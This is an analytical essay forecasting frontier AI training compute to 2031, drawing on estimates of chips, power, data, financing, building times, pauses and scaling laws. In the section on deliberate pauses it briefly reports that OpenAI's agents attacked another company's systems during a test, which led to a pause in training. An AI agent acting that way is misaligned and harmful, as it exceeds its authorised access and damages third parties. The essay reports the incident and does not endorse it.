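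Memory was harder to expand. Manufacturers had sold nearly all the HBM they could make until 2026, and one analyst firm expected output to grow by only 45% a year through 2028. Much of the increase in 2024 came from converting production lines for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers and phones. Converting these lines eases the shortage for AI chips but makes memory scarcer for everyone else, including the ordinary servers in the same data centers.

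From these plans, Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30 to 100% a year, and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these imply that the computing power sold grows 1.9x to 2.9x a year. The actual rate since 2024 is about 2.5x, in the upper half of that range. Shortages may have held output back, but they have not pushed its growth below the range forecast in 2024.

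Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single developer could devote about 100 million H100-equivalents to one training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Its uncertainty range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

More recent trends also suggest that there will be enough chips for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. *AI in 2030* counts 3.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in mid-2024 and projects that installed capacity will grow by 2.3x a year, which would bring it to about 550 million by mid-2030. The 14.5 million needed for a 100-day run would be less than 3% of that. A two-month run with 16-bit numbers would need about 9%.

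However, 550 million H100-equivalents would need about 230 GW even if each used a quarter of an H100's power. That is nearly half of average US electricity generation in 2023, and almost eight times the 30 GW that Epoch AI expected to be available for AI in the US in 2030. Unless the world adds power capacity for AI much faster than the 2024 forecasts assumed, the number of chips will grow more slowly than 2.3x a year, even if TSMC can produce enough to sustain that rate.

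Wafers could become scarce later in the decade. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay arguing that the growth of compute will soon slow sharply, estimates that AI uses 5 to 10% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity. AI chip output can grow quickly by taking over the rest of that capacity, but after that it depends on new factories. The commenter expects growth in output to fall from about 1.65x a year to 1.3x. Another commenter, who admits to not knowing the exact numbers, thinks factory capacity will start to matter around 2028.

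### Data

In pretraining, a larger model needs more data, for reasons that scaling laws describe. If a developer wants r tokens for each parameter, then N = D / r, and the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D becomes:

C ≈ 6D² / r

Dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token, are commonly trained with r = 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates. At this ratio, a single pass over all of it would support a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, a tenfold uncertainty about the amount of text becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about compute. *AI in 2030* puts the stock of public human text between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, which would support a run of between 3 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

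Training datasets for language models have grown by 2.7x a year. In 2025, Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, a developer would need all 500 trillion tokens by about the end of 2027. If model size and dataset size grew at the same rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would require datasets to grow by only 2.2x a year (the square root of 5). Developers have instead been using more data per parameter, which makes models smaller and cheaper to run for a given quality but uses up the text sooner.

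*Slowdown After 2028* argues that sparse models will exhaust the supply of training data sooner than dense models would. A sparse model, such as a mixture-of-experts model, activates only some of its parameters for each token. It can reach a given quality with less training compute, but it needs more data per active parameter. The essay cites a January 2025 paper that found the optimal amount of data per active parameter to be about three times that of a dense model when one parameter in eight is active, and six times when one in 32 is.

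The essay starts from the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for Llama 3. From this it derives a ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter for a model with one parameter in 32 active. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, one of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1,400 trillion, and one of 10²⁹ would need 2,000 trillion. A single pass over 500 trillion tokens would support only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

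Developers can stretch the supply by reusing text. In a 2023 study that the essay cites, training on the same data five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new data, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Five passes over 500 trillion tokens would be enough for a sparse run of 10²⁹ FLOP if all of that text were worth using, but five passes over 100 trillion would not. One commenter doubts that the result applies to today's datasets, because the study used less than a trillion tokens, and much larger collections may already repeat the same ideas many times in different words. In the same study, though, training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on all of it, so leaving out low-quality text may do little harm.

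The figure of 240 is uncertain because it is the product of a ratio from one company's dense models and a factor from a separate study of sparse models. A developer short of text could also train a larger model on fewer tokens than is ideal, with a somewhat worse result for the same compute.

Images and video could add to the supply of training data. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the Internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which gives roughly 400 trillion tokens in total, but it considered anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens plausible. It estimated that text, images and video together would allow training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, by far the widest range for any limit it considered. Much of that range depends on whether learning from video makes a model better at tasks people value, for which there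 was little evidence.

Models can also generate training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with computer code that has to pass a test. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or tens of trillions a year. Epoch AI roughly estimated that generating good enough data for a new model would take as much compute as training the model on it. If so, a shortage of text would double the compute needed for a run but not prevent it. But errors could accumulate when models are trained mostly on the output of other models.

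Reinforcement learning answers the argument about sparse models more directly, because the model generates most of the tokens it learns from. If half of a 10²⁹ FLOP run went to reinforcement learning, pretraining would need 1,400 trillion tokens instead of 2,000 trillion. If 90% did, pretraining would need about 630 trillion.

*Slowdown After 2028* objects that reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities that pretraining has already produced. It cites an experiment in which models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. If that held generally, extra reinforcement learning could not make up for a shortage of training text.

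The experiment used modest amounts of reinforcement learning, and the essay predicted that the question would be mostly settled by 2028. 80,000 Hours has since reported a shift of training compute to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has claimed results in mathematics. Both suggest that the method continued to produce gains at a larger scale, at least where a computer can check the answers. It is still unclear whether it does as well on work that is hard to grade.

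### Communication between chips

A frontier training run divides its work among tens of thousands of chips or more, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a run can get before this exchange slows it down.

A dense model with ten times the parameters takes about 100 times the compute to train, so finishing in the same time takes about 100 times as many chips. Training updates the parameters after each batch of data. If the batch size stays the same, each batch takes only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per batch.

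Splitting a matrix multiplication across more chips increases the communication needed per arithmetic operation. The multiplication is like a cube, with the arithmetic as its volume and the data to move as its surface area. Cutting the cube into eight smaller cubes gives each chip an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so each chip moves twice as much data per operation. If the work is split far enough, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

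Larger batches would give each chip more work, but beyond a critical batch size, additional examples hardly improve each update and most of the extra compute is wasted.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that in a three-month training run on H100s, chips fall below 80% of the utilization a single chip can sustain once the run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models or 7 × 10²⁸ for sparse ones. Larger runs are still possible but less efficient. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization typically falls as the inverse cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. In the cube-root case, eight times as many chips deliver four times as much computing.

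Latency, the minimum delay of each step, sets a harder limit. The layers of a model have to work one after another, and each batch has to wait for the previous update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a model with 100 blocks of layers, each requiring four multiplications in sequence per batch, with a minimum delay of 9 microseconds each:

- One batch takes at least 100 × 4 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
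- Three months therefore allow at most about 2.2 billion batches.
- At 4 million tokens per batch, the model sees 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, it can have 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D then gives a limit of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips cannot raise it, because they would only wait for one another.

Both limits are rough, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the uncertainty at one or two orders of magnitude. The compute that latency allows grows with the square of the batch size and falls with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the batch size would quadruple it. Epoch AI's 2024 report, which assumed larger batches but slower communication, placed the latency wall between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

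Better hardware would help most if it improved bandwidth and latency together. In the simulations, cutting every delay to a tenth raises the efficient limit for dense models from 2 × 10²⁸ to only 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting all chips at the speed used within a single eight-chip server raises it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic. Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which connect 72 chips in a rack, go some way in this direction.

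Changes to training could raise the limit even more. DeepSeek researchers reported that the useful batch size grows much faster with compute than in the baseline. If that continued to hold, the efficient limit would rise to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far beyond what anyone could power. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the limit, but nobody has established how much quality they would lose.

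Spreading a run over distant sites adds relatively little delay because the sites can exchange updates once per batch instead of after every layer. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km fiber loop connecting the main US data-center hubs, with a delay of 110 milliseconds per update. With batches of 60 million tokens, such a network would allow a 300-day run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Bandwidth between the sites is a tighter limit. A single current network switch would restrict the run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but developers can install many switches and more fiber. Epoch AI expected connections to support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute, because separate sites can generate attempts without exchanging data after every step.

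### Comparing the limits with 10²⁹ FLOP

The table compares the limits. The figures for the two named sites assume 100 days of training with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization.

| Limit | Assumption | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁸ |
| Hyperion, January 2028 | 3.7 million H100-equivalents | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Power for one campus, 2030 | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
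| Power for a US network, 2030 | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips, 2030 | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Web text, dense model | 500 trillion tokens, one pass | 7.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Web text, sparse model | 500 trillion tokens, one pass | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Web text, sparse model | 500 trillion tokens, five passes | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Text, images and video, 2030 | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
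| Efficient communication | H100s, three months | 2 × 10²⁸ (dense) to 7 × 10²⁸ (sparse) |
| Latency wall | H100s, three months | 2 × 10³¹ |

*AI in 2030* projects a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That is within the ranges estimated for power and chips, but a single campus could support it only near the top of the range estimated for one campus. The run would probably need several sites or more than three months. It would also need repeated text or other kinds of data, and communication would somewhat reduce its efficiency on H100s. None of these limits rules out the run, but power looks the most likely to delay it.

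*AI in 2030* describes 10²⁹ FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, which is correct for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. But Grok 4, released two months before the report, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, and 10²⁹ is only 200 times that. If training compute grows 5x a year, a 200-fold increase takes 3.3 years rather than the 4.3 needed for a 1,000-fold increase, so a 10²⁹ model would arrive in late 2028. Reaching 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take growth of only about 2.6x a year from Grok 4, close to the current growth rate of the computing power of AI chips sold.

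## Money, building time and decisions to slow down

A company's stock of AI chips can grow faster than the world's supply only until the company can't increase its share any further. After that, bigger training runs depend on how much everyone spends on chips and data centers, and how quickly builders can finish the data centers.

### Shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. This includes the chips they used for research, training and serving customers, and they rent most of those chips. OpenAI reported 0.2 GW of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year. The world's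 stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

If both rates hold, the company's share changes as follows:

share after t years = initial share × (company growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's example, the top two companies start with a 20% share. After five years, their share would be 20% × (4/3)⁵, or 84%, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. Everyone else's compute would still grow by about 2.2x a year, but the two companies would have to take 30% of the new chips in the first year and 95% in the fifth.

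A company can also gain compute without adding to world supply, by renting chips that already exist. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for five companies. The shares in the last column assume a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents, the reference figure in Epoch AI's May analysis.

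| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world total, in line with the May estimate. That total is uncertain because it assumes that chips start operating one quarter after they are sold. If the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were operating, and the two companies' share was 24%. With the one-quarter delay, all five developers together had about 38% of the total. If all five grew a third faster than the world total, they would need every AI chip in the world by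 spring 2029.

Epoch AI's five-year example also assumes that the world's stock of operating compute keeps tripling each year, which is probably too fast. Chip sales, which add to that stock, are growing by 2.5x a year. The stock tripled in 2025 because that year's additions were twice as large as everything installed before. If additions keep growing by 2.5x a year, chips installed before 2025 will make up a shrinking share of the stock, and the stock's annual growth will also fall towards 2.5x.

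Suppose the stock was 1 unit at the end of 2024 and 3 units a year later. If additions grow 2.5x a year, from 2 units in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027, the stock reaches 8 units at the end of 2026 and 20.5 at the end of 2027. Its annual growth slows from 3x to 2.7x and then 2.6x. The table shows what happens to a 20% share of the stock when the amount in that share grows 4x a year.

| End of year | Share if the world stock grows 3x a year | Share if additions grow 2.5x a year |
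|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 30% |
| 2027 | 36% | 47% |
| 2028 | 47% | 74% |
| 2029 | 63% | over 100% |
| 2030 | 84% | – |

On this calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic run out of room to grow during 2029. They would have to slow down earlier if Google, Meta and others insisted on more than what was left.

Developers could also devote more of their own chips to their largest training run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs.

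### What the companies spend and earn

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models has been rising by 3.5x a year. This is consistent with compute growing 5x a year, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49x as much performance each year, so costs would rise about 3.4x. Developers can pay for this themselves only if their revenue grows about as fast.

AI revenue has grown quickly so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The sum mixes two accounting methods, because when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part the platform passes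 on.

Many of the revenue figures come from press reports based on unnamed sources. Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering is better evidence, although interim figures in such filings are normally unaudited. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 are public only through a leak, which the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Willison (2026) summarizes the newspaper's figures for the summer, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays a later Reuters report on OpenAI.

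| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing, interim |
| Anthropic run rate, July 2026 | $65 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited accounts, leaked |
| OpenAI costs, 2025 | $34 billion | Audited accounts, leaked |
| OpenAI run rate, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI run rate, October 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
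| OpenAI compute spending, 2026 | About $50 billion | Testimony by its president |

Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, after rising 144% in the second. At that quarterly rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. However, if the $65 billion run rate for July is right, Anthropic earned about $5.4 billion that month and an average of $5.8 billion in August and September, which implies growth closer to 1.7x a year within the quarter. I would not put much weight on this, because run rates and reported revenue may not cover the same sales, but it is a reason to wait for the fourth-quarter figures before extending the earlier trend.

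Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.4 billion went to serving customers and an estimated $5.9 billion or more to training, research and internal use. Revenue in the same period was $16.3 billion.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to extra computing capacity that the company bought at short notice. Demand exceeded what its long-term contracts could serve, so the loss is poor evidence that customers are losing interest.

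Most of the money for new data centers comes from larger companies. In May, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital expenditure (capex) on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capex by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. The four plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. Not all of that is for AI, but if spending on AI chips also grew by 84%, the 1.49x improvement in compute per dollar would give 2.7x as much new compute, close to the measured 2.5x.

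These companies can no longer pay for faster growth out of current earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, the four invested $496.7 billion and generated $498 billion in operating cash flow, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish financial news article. A year earlier, their operating cash flow exceeded their investment by $144 billion.

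### Borrowing against future revenue

A developer can order far more compute than it can pay for today if lenders trust it to pay later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tested this on Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt tied to the plan. Investors had arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

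About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom then has to cover part of any remaining loss.

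Broadcom's promise protects $30 billion of the debt. Most of that pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The difference of 2.75 percentage points is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. At these sites, Google covers part of the risk that Fluidstack, the intermediary between Anthropic and the building owners, stops paying rent.

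Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Later deals support this for now. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of equipment, again with a guarantee from Broadcom. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that its IPO and a private share sale had raised about $119.5 billion before fees.

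However, suppliers reduce each lender's risk by taking it on themselves, while depending on the same customers for sales. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, quoted by UA.News, warns that such guarantees may concentrate risk in the wider financial system. If Anthropic's revenue disappointed, Broadcom could lose sales and have to honor its guarantees at the same time. Epoch AI's case shows that lenders will finance a fast-growing company with strong backers, but it is weaker evidence about lending in a year when AI revenue stalls.

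The Information presents the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck, in its introduction to a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out AI chips and constantly need to raise money, so they have direct experience of the problem but also an interest in drawing attention to it. The article cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that one gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion. Anthropic's deals come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, or somewhat less, for chips and buildings combined.

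By November, Anthropic had commitments of $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, so payments would average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue has to keep growing to meet these obligations, but it doesn't have to grow 4x a year.

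By the same figures, the contracts guarantee little of the compute trend. Average annual payments after September 2027 are only 1.7 times those of the first year. Anthropic would need many more contracts, on top of the largest set of commitments it has ever disclosed, to keep growing its compute 4x a year.

### Longer building times

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer to build. Investors do not know how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They might instead finance a tenfold increase and see how the resulting products sell before deciding on the next one, and each added year of construction delays that decision.

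| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Time from decision to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

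Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year of delay. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, a $1 trillion cluster would arrive around 2030, but the accumulated delays would push it to about 2035. Epoch AI was confident about the direction of the effect but much less confident about its size.

Spending in 2026 has not followed this pattern. OpenAI's annual compute spending was on course to triple, rather than slowing from 2.2x growth. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. The forecast for one construction project has also improved. Epoch AI now gives a date of January 2028 for Meta's Hyperion, having earlier cited late 2029 or 2030.

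A likely reason is that investors could judge the returns without waiting for the new data centers, because revenue from existing models grew so quickly that it gave them fresh evidence every few months. This weakens the main mechanism in Epoch AI's argument for as long as revenue keeps exceeding expectations. If sales growth became ordinary, investors might again want to see what one generation of data centers earned before paying for the next.

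Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes 2.1 years to build, which is within its earlier range. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and had to pay higher prices when it needed more at short notice. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capex by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Companies can therefore spend more now to reserve extra capacity for 2028, but can add much less compute for next spring.

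Investors also still commit money in steps, though the steps are shorter than Epoch AI expected. Lenders release the money for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. From early 2027, Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the company's commitments are subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, so nearly a quarter of the total could go unspent without a default.

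In late October, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion of market value in one day after reporting their results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the fall largely to worries about AI spending. Three of the four had negative cash flow after investment. Their spending plans for 2026 barely changed, however, and Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range three weeks later.

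Bank of America expects capital spending by the largest cloud companies to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be about 1.6 times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, although the estimate may include other companies. With better chips, it would pay for roughly 2.4 times as much new compute as in 2026, which is almost the current growth rate. Chip factories matter more towards the end of the five years. A factory approved in late 2026 would open between late 2030 and late 2031, too late to contribute much to training runs before the deadline.

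### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to train less than they could. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, after its agents attacked another company's systems during a test. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

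In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and some other uses of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition depends on the outcome of safety work, so the announcement alone gives no basis for estimating how long the pause will last.

The effect on a five-year total is easier to calculate. Suppose growth stops completely for p months and then resumes at its old rate g. The total becomes

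g^(5 − p/12)

A two-week pause in a 5x trend lowers the five-year total by about 6%. The table gives the result for longer ones.

| Pause | At 2.5x a year | At 3.6x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98x | 605x | 3,125x |
| 3 months | 78x | 439x | 2,090x |
| 6 months | 62x | 319x | 1,398x |
| 12 months | 39x | 168x | 625x |

Even these figures probably overstate the loss from a pause in training. Builders keep installing chips while a developer waits, so its next run can be as large as it would have been without the pause. The model arrives later, but the largest run by the end of 2031 may be no smaller. A pause in construction would slow the growth of training compute for longer, as would a long halt that made investors doubt future revenue.

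Slower growth over the whole period has a larger effect than any pause so far. Slowing growth from 5x to 3.6x a year for five years reduces total growth as much as a one-year pause. Slowing it to 2.5x is equivalent to a pause of a little over two years.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this kind of slowdown in the improvement of AI models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) contrasts the appeal with the company's expansion. The two are compatible, since Anthropic could use its new chips to serve customers or to test models for longer before release. But the company's commitments make restraint more expensive, because it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

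### Three scenarios to the end of 2031

The three scenarios differ in how fast the largest training run grows from the end of 2026. In the first, it grows 2.5x a year, only as fast as the supply of new chips. In the second, it grows 3.6x a year, which is the recent trend without any further increase in the length of runs. In the third, it continues to follow the full trend of 5x a year.

The spending each requires depends on the share of the world's chips that the largest run uses. That share was about 2.5% in 2025. If one company held a third of all AI compute and devoted three-quarters of that to a single run, the share would reach 25%. This is close to a practical maximum, because the company would have little compute left for customers and experiments.

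If chips keep improving by 1.49x a year per dollar, each dollar buys 7.3x as much compute after five years. Starting from $1 trillion of AI capex in 2026, a rough estimate for 2031 is:

capex in 2031 = $1 trillion × growth in compute ÷ 7.3 ÷ increase in the run's share

| Scenario | Growth over five years | Annual capex in 2031 if the share stays at 2.5% | Annual capex in 2031 if the share rises to 25% |
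|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply: 2.5x a year | 98x | $13 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| No longer runs: 3.6x a year | about 600x | $82 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Full trend: 5x a year | 3,125x | $426 trillion | $43 trillion |

For comparison, world output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to a World Bank figure quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). All the costs are in constant dollars and would be about 1.6 times higher if chips improved by only 1.35x a year, the rate Epoch AI used in its work on the length of training runs. They could also be higher because buildings and power equipment may not get cheaper as fast as chips do.

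The 2.5x scenario could happen with little growth in spending if one developer concentrated its chips on a single run. If the share of chips used for the largest run stayed constant, even this scenario would need capex to grow by 68% a year until it equalled 11% of 2025 world output. Capex has recently grown at about that rate, but from a much smaller base.

If training compute grows 3.6x a year, capex would still have to increase eightfold even if companies gave one model a higher share of their chips. Also extending the run from two months to 8.6 months would reduce the required capex to about $2 trillion a year. That is feasible if AI revenue keeps growing strongly, but a company would have to give most of its chips to one model for much of a year.

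Growth of 5x a year for the full five years would cost about $10 trillion a year by 2031, or 8% of 2025 world output, even with both the higher share and the longer run. I don't see where that money would come from unless AI had already enlarged the economy considerably. The full trend is therefore not independent evidence that AI will transform the economy by 2031, because it would probably require much of that transformation to happen first.

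Growth seems more likely to start fast and then slow than to hold at any of the three constant rates. Developers can raise their shares quickly at first, and they have already financed much of the capacity that will open in 2027 and 2028. Two more years at 5x followed by three at 2.5x would give a total increase of about 390x. One year at 5x followed by four at 2.5x would give about 195x.

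## How model performance changes with compute

If the compute used in the largest training run grows 2.5x to 5x a year, it would increase 98x to 3,125x in five years. Researchers can predict fairly well how much an increase of that size would improve a model's predictions of text, but they can predict much less well which tasks the model would then be able to do.

### What a scaling law says

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.9 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 15%.

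A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss was proportional to compute^(−0.05) when the developer chose the model size well. Ten times the compute therefore reduced loss by about 11%. Their formula sets no lower limit on loss, although they expected the trend to flatten at some point.

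Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a lower limit to more than 400 models. It appears in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A / N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters.
- B / D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens.

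The other letters are positive constants that the researchers estimate from the data. Everything above E is called reducible loss.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. To find the best choice, replace D with C / 6N and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and they shrink at the same rate:

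reducible loss ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ / (α + β)

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the same exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that α and β are nearly equal in practice, so the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with scale.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much data and clearly outperformed Gopher.

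### The corrected constants and a worked example

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors in a chart and repeated the fit. They found that the original optimization had stopped too early, and the original team confirmed the cause. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla.

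| Constant | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| γ, calculated from α and β | 0.155 | 0.178 |

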